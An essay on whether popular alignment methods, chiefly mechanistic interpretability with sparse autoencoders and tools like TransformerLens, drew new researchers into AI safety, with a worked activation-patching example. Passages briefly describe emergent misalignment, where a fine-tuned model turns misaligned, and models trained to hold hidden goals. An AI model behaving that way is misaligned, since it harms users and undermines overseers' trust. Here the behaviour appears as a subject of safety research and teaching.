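# Fashionable alignment methods as a way into AI safety research: how many new people did they bring?

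## What does it mean to say that a method recruited people?

AI safety research tries to keep future AI systems from doing large, unintended harm. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey that sorts some 800 links to work in the field, includes efforts to make systems follow instructions, give them acceptable values, control them and restrain their capabilities. Alignment is the part of this work that tries to make systems do what their developers intend. Some of its many methods become fashionable, meaning that for a time they draw a disproportionate share of newcomers, projects and mentors. The clearest case since 2020 is mechanistic interpretability. People who defend its popularity often say it brought researchers into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out.

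Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. Training produces the procedure that a language model follows, so nobody writes it down. Researchers try to recover it from the model's numbers, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads the sequence ABABA and predicts B. Some of its attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in a text, locate an earlier A, and others pick out the letter that came after it. In the strict sense of the term, researchers must show that such internal parts cause the output. Many people now use the term for any study of a model's internals, and some use it for whatever one particular community produces.

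A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for one obstacle in this work. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little. The SAE is a small second network that rewrites the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the simplest version, an activation vector x gives features f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the features give back an approximation x̂ = Vf + c. Training minimises

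‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared term keeps the approximation close to the original, the sum pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, a person can name what each feature stands for, such as legal language or the names of cities. Saphra and Wiegreffe caution that SAEs assume linearity, and that researchers still need resource-intensive experiments to show that a feature causes anything. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss the technique under the more general name "sparse dictionary learning".

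People can use a popular alignment method without becoming AI safety researchers. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes a model's behaviour without explaining it. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. AI companies use RLHF to build ordinary chat products, so an engineer can practise it for years without any interest in safety.

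An entry route is anything through which a newcomer starts doing AI safety research, whether a tool, a tutorial, a problem list, a course or a fellowship. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a funded fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, that pairs new researchers with senior mentors for about three months. Some fellows receive an extension of six months or more. The summer 2026 cohort was the program's largest, with 120 fellows according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a London bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches about thirty people at a time the machine-learning engineering used in safety work. Its course materials are free online, and a Slack group supports people who study them on their own.

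### Popular methods from 2020 to 2026

Chris Olah coined the term mechanistic interpretability. The approach became known through the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks, published from March 2020 to April 2021. In 2021 the researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic turned to language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of the work until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong rather than in academic venues. By then newcomers favoured it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) reported that interpretability hackathons at Apart Research, which organises short research contests, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. He also reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability.

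Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 set off a rush of follow-up work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven examples from 2024 alone. They also cite Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who observed in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

Expectations for mechanistic interpretability fell in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team in the field, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July that he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. In December his team announced a pivot to "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lighter tools to concrete safety problems and checks progress on measurable proxy tasks. Two such tools are probes, simple classifiers that read information off a model's activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to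 change what the model does. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, however, argues that the original programme is still making plenty of progress. ARENA's outline for its October 2026 course includes probes, steering vectors and pragmatic interpretability, but not sparse autoencoders. It also includes RLHF, model evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and AI control (safeguards that should hold even if a model works against them).

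### The recruitment claim

Defenders of fashionable methods can argue that a method may fail as science and still succeed as recruitment, because the people it brought in can keep working in the field after the method is abandoned. Even if sparse autoencoders produce nothing useful, the people who learned to train them can still run experiments on language models, know others in the field, and can move to whatever looks better next.

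Some careers look like this. Daniel Tan describes having "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon" (SAEs are sparse autoencoders). He built a visualisation tool at a hackathon, joined the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, and came to suspect that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits, the sub-networks that carry out particular tasks. He then changed methods and kept doing research. We can't tell from his account what he would have done if SAEs had never become popular.

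In his essay, Segerie rejects almost every argument for interpretability as a way to reduce risk, but he tentatively offers outreach as the best one he has found. He calls interpretability a honeypot that is "very successful for recruiting new technical people", most of whom, he thinks, should then work on something else. He also quotes a commenter, Raymond D, who holds that no other approach to alignment comes close as a way to introduce outsiders to the problem. Segerie's claim is more demanding than the usual one because recruits have to enter the field through interpretability and then leave it for other work.

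The claim is a chain, and it needs every link.

1. The method was easy to start. A newcomer could run a real experiment with free tools and little money, and could do so more easily than with other alignment methods.

2. People started with it. Hackathon attendance and project counts bear on this link, and it is the best documented of the six.

3. They were new to the field. Counts mislead here, because "the field" may mean interpretability or AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how academics who had studied language models for years began to call their work mechanistic once the label brought students, grants and attention. Each of them adds one to the number of mechanistic interpretability researchers and nobody to AI safety.

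4. They would not have come anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the people who built the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, and that arguments about existential risk often drew them. For those people the worry came before the method. They might well have taken up another method had this one not existed.

5. They stayed. What counts is staying in AI safety, and a person can do that while dropping the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that many researchers may leave mechanistic interpretability if opinion in the alignment community turns against it, which would hurt the recruitment claim only if they left safety work too.

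6. The field gained someone it lacked. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring needs, finds strong pipelines for young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people who could mentor them. One more junior researcher is worth less under those conditions than the same person would be in a field short of juniors.

Some people drop out at each step, so modest losses compound. Suppose 100 people start with a fashionable method. If half are new to AI safety, half of those would not have come otherwise, half of the remainder stay, and half of those who stay fill a real gap, the field gains about six people. If the share at each step is four-fifths, it gains about 41. These figures are invented, but they show how two observers can agree that 100 people started with sparse autoencoders and still disagree by a factor of six or seven about how many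 people the field gained.

### One engineer, four histories

The fourth link is the hardest to establish, because it concerns something that did not happen. Ruth, an invented software engineer, maintains payment systems for a bank. In early 2024 she comes across a free interpretability tutorial, spends a few weekends studying the internals of a small language model, and posts what she finds. A year later she has a job at an AI safety organisation. In each of the histories below, she would sincerely tell an interviewer that interpretability brought her in.

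In one history, Ruth had no plans to leave the bank and would have worked on payments until she retired if she hadn't found the tutorial. This makes her a counterfactual entrant, someone who works on AI safety but would not have done so without the tutorial. The field has gained her whole career in AI safety. Defenders of fashionable methods usually have this history in mind.

Perhaps, though, news about AI had been unsettling Ruth for some time, and she would have made the same move in 2027 without the tutorial. In that case the effect of the tutorial was acceleration, which means bringing someone into the field sooner than she would have come anyway. The gain is about two years of her work. That may still be valuable, especially to someone who believes the next few years will decide how AI turns out, but it is much less than a career. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator,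 lists faster career transitions into AI safety among its main goals.

In another version, Ruth had already decided to work on AI safety, and the tutorial led her to choose interpretability over model evaluations. This is diversion, which moves someone who was already entering AI safety from one method to another without adding anyone to the field. Diversion can still do good or harm, depending on where her work would be more useful. Students at the ML4Good bootcamps, which introduce people to AI safety, were all drawn to interpretability at first, and Segerie writes that he himself redirected too many people towards it.

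In the last history, as in the first, Ruth would never have left the bank without the tutorial, but the safety organisation had only one opening and another finalist just as good. Ruth's arrival causes displacement, because she fills a post that the other finalist would otherwise have filled. If he builds advertising software instead, the field is no larger than it would have been. If he finds other work in AI safety, the field has gained one person. Displacement therefore depends on whether people or posts are scarce, and it can cancel the gain from recruiting someone who would not have come otherwise. It is most likely in junior posts, if the pipelines for young researchers are as strong as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports.

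A method's popularity can also drive people away from the field. Segerie observed in 2023 that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and that applicants tried hard, were rejected and lost motivation. An applicant who was rejected and went back to a job in banking might have stayed if she had started with a less crowded method. Counts of entrants leave out people like her, so they overstate the net effect of the method's popularity by the number of people it discouraged.

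### The method or the programme

Suppose that Ruth came through ARENA. She may have applied because it was a free, well-run bootcamp, and would have applied just as readily if it had taught only evaluations. In that case she is part of the programme effect, which covers entrants who came because a training programme existed. Or she may have applied only because she wanted to study the insides of language models, and would have ignored a course on anything else. She would then be part of the method effect, which covers entrants who came because a particular method was on offer. Some people would not have come without both, so they belong to both effects, and adding the two totals counts them twice. ARENA also reports that some of its alumni go on to MATS, so both programmes can count the same newcomer as a success.

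Researchers can estimate a programme effect with a near-miss comparison between applicants just above a programme's admission line and those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike in talent and motivation, so a later difference in how many work in AI safety probably comes from the programme. MATS states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but gives no matching figure for the people it narrowly rejected. A near-miss comparison would not measure the method effect, however, because both groups had already chosen to apply. If an interpretability tutorial first interested them in the field, it did so for both groups, and the difference between them would not reflect its influence.

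## What made some methods easy for a newcomer to start?

Ruth, the invented bank engineer, needed only a few weekends to find something inside a language model because other people had already written the software. In early 2022 she would have spent those weekends writing it herself. Anyone could download and run an open model such as GPT-2, but the common libraries were made for using or training models and gave little help with looking inside them. She would have had to search the model's source code for the right layer, write a function to intercept the numbers passing through it, and split the layer's output into the contributions of its separate attention heads. She would have had to redo much of this for the next model, because its programmers had arranged and named the parts differently.

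### Free tools and notebooks

Neel Nanda ran into this problem when he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own. In 2022 he released a library called TransformerLens, taking much of its design from Garcon, Anthropic's in-house tool for examining models. TransformerLens loads an open model in a line or two of code, gives the internal parts standard names, and can cache the activations from a run. It also provides hooks, points where a user can insert a short function to read, delete or replace activations while the model runs. The current version loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 families.

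Nanda wrote in the library's documentation that he wanted people without a company's infrastructure to be able to enter the field, and that a small model in a Colab notebook was enough for many important open problems. Colab is Google's service for running Python in a web browser, and it offers limited free use of a GPU, a processor that runs neural networks quickly. Nanda also supplied questions to go with the library in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

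Decode Research's *SAELens* does a similar job for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A beginner can load one that somebody else has trained, instead of collecting activations from a great deal of text and finding a workable balance between accuracy and sparsity. The documentation's example is an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At each position in a text, it converts 2,304 activations into about 16,000 features. It has roughly 75 million parameters and takes up about 0.3 GB, far less memory than the language model needs.

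On the Neuronpedia website, a newcomer can explore the features of many SAEs without even opening a notebook. Visitors can search the features, type in a sentence to see which ones respond, and turn a feature up to watch the model's output change. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* advertises free tools "with no setup and no GPU". The site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that it was for a while a game with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons respond to. The team dropped the game in early 2024 to concentrate on serving researchers, and a year later it released the code with over 4 TB of data.

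Newcomers built some of these tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that draws a partial graph of the steps a model took to reach a particular output. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project.

ARENA teaches through free notebooks. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counts 33 sets of exercises in five chapters. The largest chapter, with 12 sets, covers interpretability, the study of how language models work inside. Learners fill in missing code with the help of hints and worked solutions, and they can open every day's exercises in Colab. Kaieda ran the interpretability chapter on an Apple laptop without trouble, though larger models such as Gemma can exceed a laptop's memory.

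The notebooks also make already popular methods easier for the next group of learners to choose, because those methods get exercises. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, an interpretability topic should be an active area of research to be included, and the course left out causal tracing, an influential relative of the technique described below, partly because few people were then working on it.

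### Activation patching on GPT-2 small

Activation patching is often a newcomer's first real experiment. It tests whether a certain place inside a model carries a certain piece of information. StefanHex, a member of the winter 2022 MATS cohort, wrote a tutorial that demonstrates it on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and twelve layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to.

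1. Run a clean prompt. It begins "Her name was Alex Hart" and ends on a second "Alex". GPT-2 ranks "Hart" far above any other name as the next word.

2. Run a corrupted prompt, which is the same text with "Carroll" in place of "Hart", and save its activations. The two surnames must have the same number of tokens, or the positions won't line up.

3. Run the clean prompt again with a hook just after layer 6. At the position of "Hart", the hook overwrites the 768 numbers with the ones saved from the "Carroll" run. The later layers then continue from the altered state.

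4. Measure the change in the answer. The model gives each possible next word a score, its logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. A convenient measure is

D = logit(Hart) − logit(Carroll)

The model assigns "Hart" e^D times the probability of "Carroll", so D is positive when "Hart" is more probable and negative when "Carroll" is. The effect of the patch is D in the patched run minus D in the clean run.

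In StefanHex's run, this one swap made "Carroll" the top answer and dropped "Hart" to rank 1,920. Nothing else had changed, so the model's answer depended on information held at the surname's position at that depth.

A loop then repeats the swap for every position and layer. With twelve positions and twelve layers, this takes 144 patched runs, and the results map where the information travels. On StefanHex's map, information about the surname stays at the surname's position until about layer 10, when most of it moves to the final position. The model copies the first name to the surname's position by layer 4, then moves it to the final position around layers 5 and 6.

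To find the components responsible, StefanHex switched to a two-layer model and patched one attention head at a time. One head in the first layer writes the first name into the surname's position. A head in the second layer uses that information to find the surname and copy it to the end. Together, the two heads use the same mechanism as in the ABABA example.

By a rough estimate, the experiment fits easily on an ordinary graphics card with 8 GB of memory. GPT-2 small takes up about 0.5 GB at four bytes per parameter, the residual stream for the whole prompt adds less than half a megabyte, and a complete cache adds only a few megabytes more. One run takes about 3 billion arithmetic operations and the full map about 430 billion. Such a card can do the full map in under a second, although software overhead probably stretches this to several seconds. The experiment is free to run on Colab's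 free tier, and ten seconds on a GPU rented at a dollar an hour would cost less than a third of a cent. Careless code can still fill the memory, and one reader of the tutorial reported crashes on Colab and posted a repaired notebook.

The main requirement is the learner's time. StefanHex promises practical competence in a weekend, but only to people who already know how a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) works. One software learner, who kept a log called *ARENA learning experience*, spent 42.7 hours on parts of the course and used Colab for lack of a good GPU. Kaieda calls Python essential and had more trouble keeping track of the dimensions of large arrays of numbers than with the mathematics. Someone like Ruth, who has programmed for years, can learn the method quickly, but a lawyer or a biologist would need much more time.

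A beginner can also get a result before understanding it, making the map in an afternoon and then spending weeks finding out whether the explanation it suggests is true. StefanHex could not work out what one important head in the two-layer model was doing, and warned that comparing only "Hart" with "Carroll" is a somewhat unprincipled measure. In GPT-2, the behaviour was spread across several layers, which was the reason for moving to a smaller model.

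### Other cheap methods, and some expensive ones

Interpretability was never the only thing a newcomer could try for a few dollars. Steering vectors need hardly more code than patching. A researcher runs a model on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. The difference is a vector v. In later runs she adds a multiple of it to the residual stream,

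h′ = h + αv

and reads what the model writes. If α is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the text turns to nonsense. There is no training involved, and the result is visible at once.

A researcher can run behavioural evaluations without access to the model's internals, by writing test questions, sending them to a company's model through its API (an interface that lets one program use another over the internet), and scoring the replies. At a price of, say, $5 per million tokens, a thousand questions that use 500 tokens each, including the answers, would cost $2.50. Tests in which a model works on long tasks with tools can cost far more. Writing questions that measure what they are supposed to measure is harder, and a free software library can't do that for the researcher. ARENA's chapter on evaluations covers their design as well as the code.

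Small models built to show a fault cost a little more because they involve training. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers can reproduce the fault in a small open model and then test remedies on it. Low-rank adaptation lowers the cost by leaving a large weight matrix unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and thin matrices of width 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. ARENA now has exercises on emergent misalignment too.

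By contrast, improving a capable model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes much more memory and money. Ordinary full training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, before counting activations. A common version of RLHF also keeps a frozen copy of the original model, a reward model and another network that estimates future reward. Paying people to compare answers adds $20,000 for 20,000 comparisons, at an assumed price of one dollar each. A student can learn the algorithm on a tiny model with an automatic score in place of human judgement, but can't find out this way whether human feedback still works when the answers are too difficult for people to judge, which is the question that matters for safety.

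Mathematical approaches have the opposite requirements. Agent foundations, for instance, is the search for a theory of what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about itself. It needs no GPU, but it may take years of studying logic, probability and decision theory, and even then a researcher may have no experiment to check whether she is making progress.

The first step in the recruitment claim is that newcomers could start interpretability more easily than other alignment methods. This holds when the comparison is with large-scale RLHF or theory, but it is much weaker for steering and simple evaluations. Early on, interpretability had a library made for the purpose, a course written around that library, and a supply of questions small enough for one person. By 2026, ARENA offered similar exercises for several other methods, so a newcomer no longer had to choose sparse autoencoders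 to get a guided start.

### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on request, have since made the programming even easier. The evidence about their effect on newcomers is mostly anecdotal. Kaieda worked through ARENA with Anthropic's Claude Code, asked it why a solution was correct, and used it to set up experiments that went beyond the exercises. Lin reported in 2025 that Claude Code had built a working steering application from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no corrections. Nous Research's *Saelens* is a set of instructions that an agent can load before it trains or analyses an SAE, so users don't have to learn the library's commands first.

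A coding agent that can write hooks for TransformerLens can also write an evaluation or a fine-tuning script. Agents have therefore probably made every method that fits on one GPU easier to start, and reduced the advantage that interpretability had from its free tools. They help less with RLHF that uses paid raters, because they don't lower the raters' wages.

They also help less with judgement. Kaieda plans an article about an SAE whose reconstruction error is 0.0000 but whose features are still unreadable. This can happen when λ, the weight on sparsity, is too low, because the SAE can then copy the activations perfectly without separating them into features a person could name. An agent will readily produce that number, and a beginner may mistake it for success.

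### Traction and the streetlight

Low cost explains why people could start, but it doesn't fully explain why so many preferred interpretability to other cheap work. One explanation is that it is easier to make progress in interpretability. A project can have a clear boundary, an experiment produces a result within minutes, and a failed attempt suggests the next one. Much of the work that might help to align systems more capable than people has none of these advantages, and it can be miserable to do. If so, the preference can be explained without supposing that AI companies steered newcomers towards interpretability to help them build better products.

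One objection is that quick feedback draws people to problems where progress is easy to see, even if the important problems are elsewhere. Quick feedback can show that an experiment worked, but not that it bears on the danger. If the hardest parts of alignment are vague and slow to work on, a field that rewards tidy projects will steer people to the wrong problems, and each newcomer will have sensible personal reasons for choosing them.

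Both sides can accept that interpretability is easier to work on. They disagree about what to work on when nobody knows which approach will solve alignment. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, one reader complained that alignment researchers too often reason backwards from the outcome they want, and too seldom look for work that gives useful feedback and a better understanding of how the world works. The same commenter still granted, based on Segerie's figures, that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

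*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the approach of Nanda's team, tries to direct research toward safety problems by tying projects to proxy tasks. One such task is to find the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. Another is to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Researchers still get quick feedback, but the approach works only as well as the task represents the safety problem.

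The streetlight objection is less damaging for recruitment than for research. A newcomer can learn on problems that are easy to study and then move to harder ones, as Segerie hoped interpretability's recruits would do. But a method that attracts people because its feedback is quick may attract those who dislike working without it, and they would be the least likely to move to slow, ill-defined problems. Learning to run experiments on language models also makes someone a better candidate for a well-paid job in ordinary machine learning, and some newcomers may have chosen interpretability partly for that reason.

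### What the usage figures count

Many people use these tools. TransformerLens had 19,350 weekly downloads at the end of April 2026, according to the *transformer-lens* page of DepScope, a service that tracks software packages. Ecosyste.ms, another tracker, recorded 954 stars for it on GitHub in May 2024. GitHub is the site where programmers share code, and a star works as a bookmark. SAELens grew quickly. In mid-2024, soon after its release, Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page showed 53 stars, 2,577 monthly downloads and two other packages that depended on it. By early 2026, SourcePulse's *SAELens* page showed 1,220 stars. In August 2026, Kaieda found that ARENA's course materials had 1,223 stars and 777 forks, which are personal copies of the code. That is a high ratio of forks to stars, as one might expect of exercises that people mean to do.

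Downloads are a poor count of people. If each weekly download of TransformerLens were a different person, about a million people a year would be starting to use the library, while the largest MATS cohort had 120 fellows. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download figures from PyPI, Python's main package store, highly inaccurate. The count misses reinstalls from copies saved on a user's own machine. Automated testing inflates it, since a project may reinstall its packages whenever someone changes the code, and coding agents now install packages too. Colab also inflates it because a new session usually starts from a clean machine, so a student who opens a notebook every day for a month can account for thirty downloads. *PyPI in the face*, a EuroSciPy talk about the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a package that fails on installation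 but still gets 50,000 downloads a day.

Research output is a better test of the recruitment claim, but it is also hard to interpret. TransformerLens's documentation lists eight pieces of research that involved the library, including work on how models learn arithmetic and on how to find circuits automatically. Nanda, who created the library, is an author of five of the eight, so the list doesn't separate the effect of the free tool from the effect of working with him.

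Even a perfect count of users would include academics who studied language models before TransformerLens existed, company engineers who want to debug a product, and people already committed to AI safety who would otherwise have written their own hooks. The tool saved this last group time but didn't bring them into the field. Kaieda, who fits none of these groups so far, writes for the blog of a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's services, has worked through part of the interpretability chapter, and would like to attend the London bootcamp after finishing the course. The downloads and stars already include people at this stage, who may join the field in a year or may go no further than the notebooks.

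## Did lists of open problems turn readers into researchers?

A free library lets newcomers run experiments, but they still have to decide which ones to run. In December 2022 Neel Nanda began to publish *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for newcomers who wanted to know where to start. After a starter guide and an introduction, he sorted the problems into nine posts. The topics include very small language models, models trained on a single task such as addition, image models, game-playing systems and the meaning of individual neurons.

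The list has well over 200 problems, and a searchable copy on Coda, an online document service, has 339 entries. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty and guessed how long each would take, warning that the guesses were very rough.

| Rating | Rough meaning | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner; a few days to two weeks after some preparation | 64 | Work out how a small model sorts a list |
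| B | Open to beginners, but at least several weeks | 170 | Work out how a model closes brackets in code |
| C | Harder or vaguer; up to a two- or three-month internship | 90 | Explain how a model recalls facts |
| D | Ambitious and only roughly sketched | 15 | Train a tiny model with RLHF and interpret it |

By these ratings, only about a fifth of the list suited a first project, and no problem on image models or reinforcement learning was rated A. The streetlight objection applies to the list because Nanda chose the questions he thought would be easiest to make progress on. He acknowledged that this left out less concrete directions that might matter a great deal.

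The starter guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, breaks the preparation into steps, each with a success criterion. Readers can skip any step whose criterion they already meet. Much of the guide is a commentary on tutorials by Callum McDougall, which come with exercises and solutions.

In July 2024 Nanda wrote in a note added to the series that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems to work on, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which had become popular after he wrote it. The series may have taught people skills that they later used on sparse autoencoders, but it can't have introduced them to the technique.

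### Sorting four numbers

One of the problems rated A is about how a small transformer sorts a list. The model reads, say, 4 6 2 9, then a marker, and has to continue with 2 4 6 9. Ruth, the bank engineer, could write a short program to generate the training examples, then train a one-layer model from scratch. If every list has four different digits, there are only 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible lists, so she could test the model on all of them.

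Before looking inside the model, she can ask how she would solve the task herself. Once the model has written a number y, the next number should be the smallest one in the list that is larger than y:

next(y) = min{xᵢ : xᵢ > y}

A single attention head could do this. The head gives each number in the list a score s(y, xᵢ) and converts the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(s(y, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(y, xⱼ))

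It then copies forward mainly the number with the largest weight. The head sorts correctly if s is low for every number up to y, highest for the number just above y, and lower for larger ones. With ten digits, s is roughly a table of ten rows and ten columns, plus a row for the marker. In the marker's row, the smallest digit should score highest. Ruth can calculate the table from the trained weights and check whether it has this shape.

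She can also try to disprove her rule. If she changes the 9 to a 5, the head should attend to the 5 instead of the 6 after the model writes 4. If she allows repeated numbers, her rule fails, because the second 4 in a list is not larger than the first. A model that sorts such lists must be doing something else as well, and she can next ask what that is.

This problem suits beginners because they know the right answer to every example, can make their own data, and work with a model small enough to examine completely. They can also follow Nanda's earlier work, in which he took apart a small model that does addition where the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, and found that it used trigonometry. He advises beginners to check first that an even smaller model can't do the task, since a smaller model would be easier to understand.

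Such artificial tasks were the easiest problems on Nanda's list to start, but he recommended them largely as practice and was more excited about several other parts of the list.

The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* serves a different reader, someone planning a research programme or a thesis. Sharkey and 28 colleagues from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups discuss how to improve the field's methods, how to apply them to particular goals, and which social and political questions the work raises. In the journal version, they describe their subject as the problems the field may benefit from prioritising. Ruth would still have to turn any of those problems into an experiment, which is a large part of what an experienced researcher knows how to do.

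### Who took up the problems

Readers left a partial record of what they did with Nanda's list. In March 2023 Jay Bailey made a public table of the problems so people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. In *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, Bailey (2023) asked readers to comment if they were working on a problem or knew of finished work.

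Uptake was slow at first. When *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a small play-money prediction market, opened in July 2023, the table showed existing work on only 12 problems. By September 2025, 28 of the first 98 problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* had an entry of some kind. Readers preferred the easy ones: six of the seven "Beginner problems" had an entry, compared with 22 of the other 91.

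Eight of the 28 entries give only a name or an intention to work on the problem, with no result. Others link to research that the list may not have prompted. The entry for factual recall, for instance, links to a paper whose authors could easily have chosen the subject without seeing Nanda's posts. The table also misses people who solved a problem and never reported it. It is therefore better evidence of which problems attracted people than of how many people started working because of the list.

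Some of these people were students. One wanted to use a problem for a bachelor's thesis, another was doing a project for an AI safety course run by BlueDot, a training organisation, and a third linked to what looks like a final project for a university class. They would have needed a project anyway. The list probably affected what they worked on, but students who chose an interpretability problem for a required project may have had no plans to enter AI safety. At least five entries date from after Nanda warned that the list was out of date, so some newcomers were still choosing problems from it when he would have sent them elsewhere.

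People also recommended the list. In January 2023 someone on LessWrong asked *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI alignment?* One reply suggested Nanda's series because it gave newcomers specific problems and detailed guidance, though the person replying admitted they hadn't looked at the posts closely. Someone who asks that question on LessWrong is already interested in alignment, but a spring 2023 course page at Calvin University, which linked to the list and to an interpretability hackathon, could have reached students who had never thought about it.

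To find out whether the list produced researchers, someone would need to ask the people in the table what they did next. That would be feasible for those who left contact details. Readers who tried a problem and gave up would be much harder to find, but without them nobody can say what share of readers went on to do research.

### A problem for the weekend

Apart Research held a weekend hackathon on mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda condensed his starter guide into the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for it. He told participants to watch a video about transformers, skim a demonstration of his software, copy it into a free online notebook, and then start on a problem from a short selection or the full list of open problems. He warned them not to spend the weekend installing software, and said only that they would "maybe" do something useful.

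A few entries in Bailey's table began this way. One contributor spent a hackathon on how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3 4", and reported that the same attention head took part in several versions of the task. The contributor called the work rushed and crude but hoped to continue it. Another entry, on how GPT-2 small chooses pronouns, links to a project on itch.io, the site that also hosted the interpretability hackathon. In both cases a beginner started with a written question and produced a result that other people could read, which most of the table's entries don't show.

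McDougall (2023) set a new puzzle each month in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, to accompany the first chapter of ARENA's course. The September puzzle was a model that adds numbers and the October puzzle was a model that sorts a list, both very similar to problems on Nanda's list. A person could solve each puzzle in a month of free evenings, knowing that others were working on the same model.

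A project page or a solved puzzle is good evidence of ability but weak evidence that someone went on to a research career. Segerie reported high hackathon attendance, but the attendees probably included people who returned to ordinary software jobs afterwards and others who were already looking for work in AI safety.

### From a problem to a place in MATS

Nanda never thought a list alone could turn readers into researchers. In the introduction to the series, he wrote that starting research was easier than many people feared, but that doing it well was a difficult skill and especially hard to learn without a mentor. Mentors are scarce, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he usually tells people who ask him for mentoring to apply to his stream at MATS.

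The application is a small research problem. In the August 2025 round (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*), Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He planned to take about 32 of them into five weeks of paid online training, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Based on their work in the sprint, about eight would go on to 12 weeks of paid, in-person research.

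Each pair in that last phase met Nanda for an hour and a half a week, which would come to about 18 hours over the 12 weeks. Four pairs would take six hours of his week. A researcher can supervise only a few people this closely, whereas thousands can read a list without taking any more of its author's time.

Nanda still writes lists of problems, now for MATS applicants. He published *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* for an earlier round in 2025. The first item was "thinking models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He noted that one of them was small enough to be practical to study. Readers who worked on a problem from the 2022 list got experience and perhaps a blog post, while applicants who do well on one of the newer problems may also get a mentor, a salary for several months and a published paper.

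Nanda's stream selects people as well as training them. Applicants get in by doing up to 20 hours of research well enough to beat other applicants, and then doing well in a sprint. Past participants include undergraduates with no interpretability experience, but also professors, start-up founders and researchers who had already written several good interpretability papers. The stream may have started an undergraduate's research career, but the professors were already researchers when they joined.

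About 24 of the 32 trainees leave after the sprint. They have had five weeks of paid training, so some may enter AI safety because of the stream without becoming fellows. Comparing their later careers with those of the fellows would help show how much the final 12 weeks add.

The best-known figures on what happened to Nanda's mentees come from Rob Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years. He thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies, and he said several had important posts in government or regulation. Seven out of about 50 is about 14%, a high share for such sought-after jobs, but Wiblin was speaking from memory or notes and didn't cover mentees who went to universities or non-profit groups. His figures also don't show how many of the 50 had used the problem list,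 or how many were researchers before they met Nanda.

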